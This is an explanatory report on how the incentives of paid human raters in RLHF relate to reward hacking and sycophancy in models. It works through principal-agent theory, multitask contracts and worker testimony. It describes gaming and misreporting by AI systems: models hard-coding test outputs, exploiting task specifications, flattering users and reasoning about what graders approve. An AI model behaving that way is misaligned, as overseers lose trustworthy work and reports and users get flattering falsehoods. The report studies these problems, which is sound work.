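# Rater incentives and model incentives: do the pressures on paid human raters mirror, or cause, reward hacking and sycophancy in the AI models they train?

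## How paid rating work becomes a training signal

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers, then train the models on those judgments. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer turns people's choices between answers into a numerical score, then trains the model to produce answers that score highly. This report uses "rater" to mean anyone paid to compare, score or write answers, whether for training or evaluation.

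Employers score paid raters by timing them, testing them and checking their work, and can drop them at short notice. Some raters learn to keep their scores up without doing the work those scores are meant to measure, much as some models, after enough training on a score, produce bad answers that score well. These could be two instances of the same problem, or the raters' bad habits could cause the models' bad habits. Telling these claims apart requires knowing how a rater's click is used to train a model.

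### One comparison from start to finish

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The model then goes through instruction tuning, where it learns to imitate examples of good answers to requests. Comparisons between answers usually come after that.

Suppose a parent helping with a child's homework tells a chatbot that sound travels faster in air than in water, and asks for help explaining why. The model produces two answers. A points out that sound travels about four times faster in water, and explains that instead. B agrees with the parent and gives a friendly, fluent, wrong explanation. A rater sees both answers side by side, along with written instructions on what counts as better, and picks A. The criteria in Anthropic's *model training notice*, a public account of how the company trains its Claude models, include quality, helpfulness,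 safety and accuracy.

The usual reason for asking raters to compare answers rather than write better ones is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. The verdict is only relative, so if both answers had been wrong about sound, the less wrong one should still have won. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but the training used only which answer won, so a near-guess counted as much as a confident choice.

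A reviewer may check the rater's choice, and can reject it, lower the rater's score or remove the rater. A choice that isn't rejected becomes a preference label, a record that response A is better than response B for this prompt.

The developer uses a large collection of these labels to train a reward model, which is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for any answer. The standard recipe goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 modelled the outcomes of paired comparisons. Give each answer a positive strength p, and let the chance that A beats B be A's share of the total, p_A/(p_A + p_B). Neural networks naturally output numbers that can also be negative, so Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course built on the textbook, rewrites each strength as exp(r), where r is the score. The formula becomes:

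P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same chance.

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable. The penalty for each label is −log P(chosen beats rejected), using natural logarithms. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. The label for B also pushes the gap between the scores about 2.7 times as hard (0.73 against 0.27). If raters see many similar pairs and choose A 73% of the time, the pushes in the two directions cancel and the gap settles at 1. The gap therefore reflects how lopsided the raters' votes were, regardless of why they voted that way.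 Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and it remains in use mainly because it worked in early RLHF.

The language model in training, which researchers call the policy, now writes answers to a stream of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. What the developer maximises is:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

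The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. A lower β or a longer run increases optimisation pressure, so the policy moves further towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Raters never see most of the answers the policy produces during this training. The rater's original click only slightly raises the reward model's scores for answers like A, which could mean answers that correct the user, answers of A's length, or answers that open the way A did. The last possibility is a known problem called prefix bias, where the beginning of an answer has an outsized effect on which answer wins. Lambert lists it among the flaws that pass easily from data to model.

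Developers still buy these comparisons. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it uses data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing." Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code* describes contractors for the data company Snorkel choosing between code from two models without knowing which versions they were judging. AI systems now make many comparisons too. A chapter summary from the technical publisher Manning describes a common division of labour in which people judge the hard or sensitive cases and AI supplies the bulk of the data. According to Lambert, no one outside the laboratories knows how the newest models' preference data splits between the two.

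### What else raters produce

Besides picking the better answer, paid workers write material for training and testing models. For *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers in what the article describes as a growing supply chain for data. Some write the ideal answer to a prompt, known in the trade as a "golden output". Others write out each step they took to reach it, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Both kinds of demonstration suit instruction tuning, where the model imitates them directly and no reward model is involved. Other workers write "stumpers", prompts that the current model fails on, which give developers new material for training and testing.

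Paid raters also produce corrections. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Canadian journalist Khaleda Khan describes spending six months at Elon Musk's company xAI, where she corrected transcripts of accented speech, flagged unnatural phrasing and traced how the chatbot Grok had come to make up facts. A corrected answer can be used as a demonstration in instruction tuning, and it can also be paired with the faulty original as a ready-made preference label.

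Raters also score single answers. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account of rating work, describes grading a chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 against a guideline "bible" and having to justify each grade. Developers mostly train on comparisons and keep such scores as side information, or use them to evaluate a finished model.

The rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain, has changed the industry more than any other product. Dzieza traces the demand for rubrics to a worry that grading chatbots' answers had made the chatbots sound clever without making them reliable. Programming was the exception, because software can run code and check whether it works. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics as the reward in fields that lack such an automatic check. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*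 (2026) describes the calculation as a weighted sum, in which the answer's score on each criterion is multiplied by that criterion's weight and the results are added. A rubric for the homework question might give 5 points for stating that sound is faster in water, 2 for an explanation a child could follow and 1 for a kind tone. Answer B, which is fluent and friendly, would score 3 points out of 8.

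Another language model usually does the marking. In an experiment reported in *Rubricon* (2026), software also wrote the training rubrics. The experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,204 health prompts, with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the marker, and used expert-written rubrics only for the final grading. When people write the rubrics, a careless criterion misgrades every answer the model tries on that prompt, whereas a careless comparison is one bad label among thousands.

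### Who employs raters, and how

Laboratories hire some raters themselves, as xAI hired Khan, but much of the work goes through vendors. Mercor, founded in 2023, told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week; its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates and runs the platform Outlier. Surge AI runs DataAnnotation. It supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned engineering contractor, has supplied raters to Google. Pay varies widely. Mercor puts its own average at $111 an hour and the average across AI trainers at $31, while Dzieza found that thousands of Mercor's workers were moved from a $21 project to the same job at $16.

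A laboratory buys labels in batches. Lambert describes a smaller contract as about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries, with much of the early material thrown away. Between batches, the laboratory trains on what it has and often changes its requirements. Dzieza reports that new instructions make each task slower, so the vendor's price estimate turns out wrong and the vendor cuts pay or rushes the workers. Raters commonly know the buyer only as "the client".

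Vendors manage raters they never meet through pay, time limits, quality checks and the threat of removal. They pay by the hour or by the task and set a target time for each task. One rater told the Turkish news site bianet, for *Humans in the machine*, that a client slashed the time allowed and that work beyond the limit went unpaid. Vendors can mix in golden questions, which are tasks whose answers they already know (unrelated to the "golden outputs" above). They can also compute agreement scores, which measure how often a rater's answers match those of other raters or a reviewer. Reviewers check finished work. Vendors can also remove raters without explanation; workers on Surge AI's platform told Dzieza that they log in one day and find no tasks.

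None of these levers measures whether the model improves, which is what the laboratory is paying for. According to Lambert, a team hopes to see that improvement by the fourth or fifth week, long after the rater has moved on to other tasks or lost the job.

### Reward hacking and sycophancy

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes five tests, and the model writes a program that just looks up the five expected outputs. The program passes every test but is useless for any other input. The model need not intend to cheat, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned the reward. A reward model can be exploited in a similar way. Scale AI's *rubrics as rewards*, an explainer from a company with a commercial interest in the alternative, criticises RLHF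 for reward functions prone to "spurious correlations", meaning that an answer can score highly for features that tend to accompany good answers without making them good.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Answer B is an example because it went along with the parent's mistake about sound. It is also reward hacking if the developer wanted accuracy and the reward model gave higher scores for agreement. Lambert traces sycophancy to something in people that labelling instructions usually don't cover. He also raises a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers. A rater whose own prompt contained a mistake would be choosing between an answer that corrects them and one that tells them they were right.

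### Resemblance and inheritance

Resemblance is the claim that raters who game their scores and models that game their rewards are responding to the same kind of pressure. One could settle it by comparing how raters and models are scored and what each then does, without tracing any labels through training. Inheritance is the claim that flaws in raters' incentives affect what models do through the training data. One could test this causal claim by changing how a vendor pays or checks its raters, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing whether the trained model behaves differently.

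The program that looks up five expected outputs shows how the pressures on raters could mirror reward hacking without causing it. Software graded the task, so no rater's shortcut on it produced the reward. Yet the behaviour looks much like that of a rater who works out which tasks are golden questions and takes care only over those.

In the reverse case, the rater's incentives shape a model that faces no similar incentives itself. A rater short of time might have a chatbot write the demonstrations, verbal tics included. (A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint, for *Job seekers find a new source of income*, that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI.) Instruction tuning would then copy the tics into the new model. The model has no reward to game at that stage because it is only imitating text.

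A third case makes inheritance harder to test: a well-paid, unhurried rater may sincerely prefer Answer B. Enough such labels could make a model sycophantic even though the rater's working conditions played no part. The model's behaviour alone would not show whether its raters were sincere, rushed or trying to please a reviewer. Outsiders can seldom check, because laboratories rarely publish their instructions to raters or the resulting labels. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes the link from data to behaviour as "largely unaudited" and considers it an open question whether labels made in a workplace transfer to the model's eventual users.

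## Paying a worker on a measure and training a model on one

A company that buys labels cannot see how carefully a rater read the two answers, because a click after two minutes' thought looks the same as a click after two seconds. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work whose quality the principal cannot observe directly. They have studied such problems since the 1970s, and their theories allow a fairly exact comparison between the rater's situation and the AI model's.

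Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, apply the standard model to rating. The company moves first and announces how it will pay. The rater then settles on a level of effort, θ, between 0 (a coin flip on every comparison) and 1 (full attention to every comparison). The company never sees θ. It checks n of the rater's answers, estimates θ from the results and pays an amount w that depends on the estimate. What the rater gets out of the job is:

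G(w) − E(θ)

Here G(w) is what the pay is worth to the rater, and E(θ) is the burden of the effort. Each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so the rater would rather have steady pay than a gamble with the same average. The better the rater's work already is, the greater the burden of improving it further. The company gets μ(θ) − w, the value of the data minus the pay. The rater takes the job only if they expect at least U₀ from it, the satisfaction they could get by turning it down and, say, working for someone else.

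If the company could see θ, it would specify the effort it wanted and pay a fixed sum for it. Since it can't, pay has to depend on the checks, and so partly on luck. Liu and colleagues judge a payment scheme by how far the company's payoff falls short of what it would be if the company could see θ.

### Why a pass mark pulls effort down

The simplest scheme is a threshold bonus, where the rater gets base pay plus a fixed sum if their score on the checked answers reaches a set mark. If the mark is 90%, the rater needs at least 18 right out of 20 checks, or 180 out of 200. If the checks are independent, the chance of earning the bonus depends on the rater's true accuracy as follows.

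| True accuracy | Chance of passing with 20 checks | Chance of passing with 200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 93% | 84% | 96% |
| 91% | 73% | 74% |
| 89% | 62% | 38% |

The bonus is $100, and letting accuracy slip from 95% to 93% saves the rater effort worth $6. With 20 checks, the slip costs about $8.50 in expected bonus, so the rater stays at 95%. With 200 checks, it costs only about $4, so the rater lets accuracy slip. Ten times as much checking has made the rater less careful. But slipping further, from 93% to 91%, costs about $22 with 200 checks, compared with about $10 with 20, so the heavily checked rater settles a little above the pass mark.

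*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out the general case. Plotted against quality, the extra expected bonus from a small improvement is roughly a bell curve centred near the pass mark. Far above the mark, extra care earns almost nothing because the rater would pass anyway. The rater keeps improving until the extra bonus no longer covers the extra effort, which happens on the upper slope of the bell. As n grows, the bell narrows and the rater's chosen quality approaches the mark, with the gap shrinking roughly as √(log n/n).

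The company can respond by raising the mark. If it wants 95% accuracy and checks a great many answers, it can set the mark just under 95%. But a rater who does exactly what the company wants will then sometimes lose the bonus through bad luck, and people who dislike that risk need higher pay to accept it. As a result, the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks only as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of answers checked. Progress is this slow because the rater reacts to the rule. If the rater's effort were fixed in advance, at a level clear of the mark, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially with more checks.

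A linear contract pays in proportion to the score. At $4 for each percentage point, a slip from 95% to 93% costs the rater $8 on average, whether the company checks 20 answers or 200. A two-point slip costs the same at any starting level of accuracy. More checks only reduce how much of the pay depends on luck. Under this contract the company's shortfall shrinks as 1/n, and Liu and colleagues prove that no other kind of contract can make it shrink faster. Going from 20 checks to 200 would cut the shortfall to a tenth under a linear contract and to about a quarter under a threshold bonus. These rates describe what happens as n gets large and leave out constants, so they don't establish which scheme is better for a company that can afford only 20 checks.

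Earlier theory had favoured the threshold bonus. Mira Frick and colleagues showed in 2023 that the shortfall vanishes exponentially if the worker can choose from only a few effort levels, so that easing off means a visible drop. Real raters can ease off by smaller amounts, such as skimming slightly faster or skipping one fact-check in ten, and a small enough change is hard to tell from luck. In the special case where raters care only about their average pay, a suitable linear contract achieves the ideal with any number of checks.

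### Term by term

The language model's counterpart to the rater's formula is the RLHF objective, which is average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. Both formulas subtract a term from a gain, but the analogy is looser than this similarity suggests.

| In the rating job | In training a model | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| The company, which sets the pay | The developer, who sets the reward | Closely |
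| Hidden effort, θ | The quality of the policy's answers | Partly: the developer can read any answer, but can't always judge it |
| Pay, w | The reward model's score | Partly: a rater can spend the pay, while the score only guides updates |
| The worth of pay to the rater, G(w) | None | |
| The cost of effort, E(θ) | β × distance from the starting model | Loosely |
| The n checked answers | A score for every answer in training | Partly |
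| The option to turn the job down, U₀ | None | |
| None | The starting model | |

The lack of a counterpart to G(w) in model training has a large effect. Luck in a rater's pay costs the company money because the rater dislikes risk. The training formula uses average reward, so a lucky score on one answer and an unlucky score on another cancel in the objective. The convergence rates above measure the cost of risk to a worker, not how fast a policy's behaviour improves.

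A rater's effort is only a loose match for the distance penalty in model training. A rater has to make an effort to be careful on every task, whereas a model that already gives accurate answers incurs no penalty for continuing to do so. The distance penalty applies to any change from the starting model, for better or worse, so a model that starts out flattering users is penalised for learning to stop. The penalty is useful when the starting behaviour is decent and the reward is unreliable. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk by Laidlaw (2025), proposes a remedy for reward hacking that balances pursuing an imperfect reward against staying close to a reference pattern of behaviour. The model of rater incentives has no equivalent, since only pay discourages a rater in it from abandoning good habits.

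A threshold also works differently in training than in pay. If a developer gives each program 1 point for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the average reward over thousands of programs rises in step with the share that pass. A fall from 95% to 93% lowers the average as much as a fall from 85% to 83%. In that respect the reward resembles a linear contract rather than a threshold bonus. The threshold still matters within each program, because once the code passes the tests, the reward does nothing to encourage code that also works on other inputs. A rater drifts down towards a threshold to save effort, whereas a model that stops at the tests may never have received a reward for anything beyond them.

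In the rating model, more checks reveal more of what the rater is doing, and with enough checks the company's payoff approaches the ideal. In RLHF, the reward model scores every answer the policy produces in training, which is like checking all of a rater's work. Reward hacking still happens, so too little checking cannot be the whole problem. The rating model lacks a term for the parts of quality that no check measures.

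### What the measure leaves out

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, set out to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. Their explanation is that most jobs have several parts, some easier to measure than others, and rewarding the measurable part draws effort away from the rest. The best incentive for the measurable part may therefore be a weak one, or none. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to a broader view in which employees have many tasks and firms use many tools besides pay.

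*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) restates the result for AI systems. In its model, an agent divides limited effort among several kinds of quality. Each kind has a weight, w, for how much the principal values it, and each measured kind also has a weight, r, for how much the evaluation rewards it. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as though a measured kind of quality were worth λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured kind only (1 − λ)w.

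Suppose a rater has an hour to divide between picking the right answer in comparisons that feed the agreement score and looking up claims that no reviewer will check. The company values both equally (w = 1), and the quality of each grows with the square root of the time spent on it, so the company's ideal split is 30 minutes each. If r = 1 for the scored part and λ = ½, the scored part counts for 1 to the rater and the unscored part for ½. With square roots, the rater's best split is proportional to the squares of those weights, 1 to ¼, so the rater spends 48 minutes on the scored part and 12 on the rest.

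If the reward triples, the weights become 2 and ½, and the unscored part gets less than 4 minutes. With no reward for the score, both parts count for ½ and the split returns to 30 minutes each. This is a simple version of Holmström and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage. The argument assumes that the rater works the full hour regardless and cares somewhat about doing the job well. A rater who cared only about pay would have no reason to do either part under a fixed wage.

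A good golden question has an answer that nearly everyone would agree on, because otherwise a wrong answer proves nothing. Careful work therefore earns the most on clear-cut comparisons, and the theory predicts that raters who can recognise these will save their attention for them. They would then take less care over the hard, ambiguous cases, where the developer most needs human judgment. Liu and colleagues accordingly recommend golden questions that look like ordinary tasks. A rater who can't tell which tasks are golden questions has to take care over all of them, which makes the measured and unmeasured parts of the job harder to separate. However, even a perfectly disguised golden question tests only for mistakes that its author thought of.

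*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares faulty reward functions with incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts fall short because nobody can foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts can't enforce terms about things they can't verify. The paper argues that developers write faulty reward functions for similar reasons. They can't foresee every situation, engineering costs money, and nobody knows how to turn some goals into a reward. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), a complete contract for a language model would need the right reward for every possible pair of input and output. Developers can't write that down, so they fit a reward model to a limited number of comparisons and hope it generalises.

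On this view, rewards are normally faulty. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing game by rewarding the points it scored, expecting it to race. The system learned to score highly by circling some targets without ever finishing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask lesson to a self-driving car, where speed is easy to reward and courtesy towards other drivers is hard to reward. Rewarding speed less strongly may make the car better overall, much as a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores and have them teach test-taking.

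Wang and Huang prove the corresponding result for trained models. If the evaluation covers only part of what matters and has some influence on behaviour, the unmeasured parts get less effort than they should, or at best the right amount. The proof holds for any training method that meets these conditions, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is, and the loss could be trivial. They acknowledge that the loss shrinks when one kind of effort serves several purposes, such as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

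They overreach when they predict the direction of the distortion, which depends on how well the evaluation rewards one kind of quality compared with the others. They claim that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its reward is below its true value. But in the rater's hour, when the reward for the scored part is cut from its true value of 1 to 0.8, that part still takes 46 minutes instead of the ideal 30.

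Their explanation of sycophancy still holds after this correction because it depends on that comparison. If raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake, a reward model trained on their labels will give too much weight to pleasing the user relative to accuracy, and training will push the policy towards flattery. Multitask theory applies to the model here as it would to a worker, but the distorted weight came from the raters, so the example involves both resemblance and inheritance.

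Recent models behave broadly as the theory predicts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model tested exploited flaws in how its tasks were specified, in coding and other domains. Rates were highest in Grok 4 and lowest in Claude models, and reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised them. That fits a theory in which stronger pressure on a measure produces more distortion. It isn't direct evidence that effort moved from unmeasured qualities to measured ones, because a model could learn to exploit a loophole without getting worse at anything else.

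When a measure leaves something out, raters have some protection that models may lack. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded for moving boxes with a person hired to do the same. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. The person walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases either, because people read unwritten terms into contracts. For the person, breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job, damaging their reputation or feeling guilty.

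Raters also know without being told that the client wants honest judgments. But several of the pressures that would make them honor that unwritten term are weak in rating work. Raters often don't know who the client is, rarely build a reputation that a future employer will see, and can lose access to the platform without learning why. They can still feel guilt and take pride in the work, and those feelings may protect the data more than the bonus does. A language model has read an enormous amount about what people expect of each other, so it is better placed than the robot to recognize unwritten terms, but it may not act on that knowledge after heavy training on a score.

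### Choosing and being changed

In the rating model, a person reads the rules, weighs the options and picks a level of effort. This is a simplification even for people. Raters may have to guess the pass mark, or whether there is one. They also get tired, but the formulas leave this out because they treat effort as a single choice covering a fixed number of tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute poor labels partly to exhaustion and lack of expertise, and they don't assume that raters mean to do bad work. A rater who misreads a comparison at the end of a ten-hour day is making a mistake, not gaming the measure. Fatigue affects only the raters directly, since a policy's behaviour doesn't deteriorate over a shift, but the resulting labels may still affect the model.

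Raters can also leave. If a vendor cuts pay, raters with better offers may quit, and the data could get worse even if those who stay work as they did before. This change in who does the rating has no equivalent for a model in training, because the model can't leave for another offer.

The most basic difference is what the incentive acts on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people have aims of their own, so an employer has to make the job worth their while. A developer sets an AI system's goal, so in principle their aims should not conflict. They argue that conflict arises when the stated reward differs from what the developer values, because the system then increases its reward in ways that leave the developer worse off. This account treats the reward as something the system pursues.

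In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed that picture for policy-gradient methods, which include the usual algorithms for RLHF. In these methods, the model acts, the algorithm computes a reward, and an update strengthens whatever processing led to the action. The model doesn't receive the reward in the way a rater receives money. Suppose a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's processing at that moment probably concerns rubbish and bins, so that is what the update strengthens. It would strengthen a desire for reward itself only if something like that desire was already there. Turner compares this with evolution, which favoured genes that spread but didn't produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes.

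Turner counts a system as really pursuing reward if it would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. A model that looks up the expected outputs of five tests doesn't necessarily pass, because it may be carrying out a distorted version of the task that training reinforced, with no regard for reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an older case that supports Turner, in which an agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. Running right had coincided with reward during training, and the agent kept doing it when the two no longer coincided.

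Some critics reply that wherever the task and the reward differ, a policy that aims at the reward will score better than one that aims at the task, so long training should favour it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. That answer is good when the reward almost always coincides with the task, but much weaker when the reward model has many exploitable flaws. The pseudonymous writer gwern, whose side of the dispute appears in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

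Turner's original case is also weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning starts. Early in reinforcement learning, they can therefore already reason about what a grader will reward, and updates can strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still expects that ordinary training alone won't produce it.

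*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a reward-seeker as a model that works out what its grader will approve and aims for that instead of what its designers intended. It notes that several frontier models, examined partway through training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted without special prompting. An earlier post published by OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), describes elaborate reasoning of this kind by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at raising capabilities. Such reasoning could also be mistaken. A model might correctly recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that it would be rewarded for following every instruction, including dangerous ones. A rater who misjudges what a reviewer is looking for makes much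 the same mistake.

Models seem to reason about graders only rarely in ordinary use. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* cites samples in which reviewers confirmed the behaviour in about 0.01% of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns, and suggests that these figures are, if anything, too low. Reasoning about a grader also doesn't prove that a model values the grader's approval for its own sake. The model might be repeating how people write about AI, or using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

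Wang and Huang's result holds however this dispute is resolved, because it assumes only that the model behaves as if it were maximising some mixture of the score and the principal's aims. A model can neglect whatever the score leaves out without wanting anything. So the claim that raters and models face a similar pressure doesn't require models to have motives like a rater's.

The difference should show when the rules change. A rater who learns that reviewers have stopped checking sources can stop checking them the same day. A model that flatters users because training updates strengthened flattery would keep flattering them after its developer started rewarding accuracy instead, until enough new updates had changed it. A reward-seeking model could switch as soon as it believed the grader had changed, much as the rater does, though that belief might be wrong.

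## Time limits and quotas: shortcuts by raters and reward hacking by models

Suppose a vendor pays $2.50 per comparison and expects each one to take ten minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. The next comparison is between two long answers about tax law, and checking them properly takes 20 minutes. A rater who does that earns $7.50 an hour. A rater who skims both answers and picks the better-written one after five minutes earns $30 an hour, as long as the vendor accepts the choice. Under per-task pay, hourly earnings are:

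pay per task × share of tasks accepted ÷ hours per task

If the vendor accepts all careful work, it would have to reject more than three-quarters of skimmed work for careful rating to pay better. Reviewers who check whether the rater chose the better answer couldn't reject that much, because even a coin flip picks the better answer half the time. So rejection alone can't make care worthwhile here. The rater also has to fear losing future work, and that fear is weak on a project that may end next week.

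*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that Outlier, Scale AI's platform, hires raters as independent contractors and pays them per task. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Outlier contractors say their hours in training and meetings are mostly unpaid. A rater who studies the instructions closely may therefore be doing so for free.

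Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but vendors often combine it with a time limit for each task. One rater at Telus described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even though the video could be three hours long. A rater who took ten minutes was still paid for five, which at $14 an hour cuts the effective rate to $7. Finishing in two minutes would not raise the rater's hourly pay, so raters have a reason to meet the limit but no reason to work faster than it requires.

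A former Outlier worker described a harsher limit on some projects, where tasks disappeared after one hour and the worker lost all pay for them. A rater who is still unsure at minute 55 can submit a guess or keep checking and risk losing the hour's pay. On another project, the worker had two hours to get an AI model to misbehave and earned nothing if the attempt failed.

### What raters report

The Telus and Outlier accounts come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 US data workers, employed by 28 vendors, and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 69% had jobs that set an estimated time for each task, and more than half of that group felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately.

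The union tested the questions on its own members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks. People with a grievance were probably more eager to answer, and the sample includes search raters and content moderators as well as people who rate chatbots. The percentages are good evidence that the complaint is widespread among the people the union reached, but much weaker evidence about the whole industry.

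Raters who complain that a timer is too short don't necessarily cut corners. More than 60% of respondents said they sometimes escalate or skip tasks because the time is too short, and 33% do so frequently every week. Skipping is the honest response, because it loses the vendor a label but doesn't put a bad one into the data. Raters can't always afford to skip, though. Two-thirds of those surveyed spend at least three hours a week waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% get paid for waiting. The rules can also discourage skipping. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

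Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands grew as projects went on, while pay and the time allowed shrank. A television producer working for Mercor saw colleagues admit on Slack that they had gone over the time limit on a tricky task, and the next day they were gone. He started working unpaid whenever he went over the limit, so it cost him money but didn't necessarily harm the data.

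A retail expert on another project, whose job was to write prompts that would defeat an AI model, responded differently when her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She asked two chatbots how to write a prompt that they couldn't answer. This is the clearest case in this reporting of a worker taking a shortcut after her time limit was cut, but it is one anonymous worker's explanation of her own behaviour.

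Other raters quit. One was the freelance communications expert who told bianet in October 2026 about slashed time limits and unpaid overruns, though she gave no figures for the cut. The project's workforce tripled at about the same time. She went from billing 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks, then left. Departures like hers would lower label quality if careful raters were the first to go, but nobody has shown that they are.

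Mercor disputes some of the criticism. A spokeswoman told Dzieza that the company offers project work that can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something more like a full-time job.

### Chatbots, spam and sabotage

Vendors seem to worry more about raters using AI to do the rating than about any other shortcut. Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects for the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, and two of them said people had lost their jobs over it. One said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

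The motives in these accounts are mixed. One contractor, who shared what they presented as a termination letter, said that they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. A fourth person, who had trained models for several companies, sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one, to sabotage the models. A more generous time limit might have helped the first person, but it would not have stopped the second from sabotaging the models.

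Lax checking can produce bad work without any time pressure. In 2025 Inc. magazine reported on internal documents about Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024, on a programme meant to employ subject experts. Landymore recounts in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that the documents described contributors submitting gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former workers said that many of these contributors still got paid because there weren't enough people to catch them. One recalled the company assigning 800 spammers to a single team. Scale said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivering anything to customers. If so, the spam may not have reached Google's models.

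Anonymous accounts like these show that the behaviour exists, but they can't show how common it is, because honest raters with nothing unusual to report rarely make the news. Vendors' removal figures would also be a poor guide, since vendors flag innocent people too. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes leaked spreadsheets that marked some Scale AI workers as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned". In the union's survey, 31% of respondents said that a vendor had suspended them at some point. Outlier locked one respondent out for three months, until a manager intervened.

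### What happens when researchers vary the pay

Experiments can separate the effect of pay from the effect of who takes the job. The best-known early ones are by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in their 2009 paper *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, different amounts per set to put sets of traffic-camera images in order. Better-paid workers sorted more sets but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, because people who earned more also thought their work was worth more, and so felt no better rewarded than anyone else.

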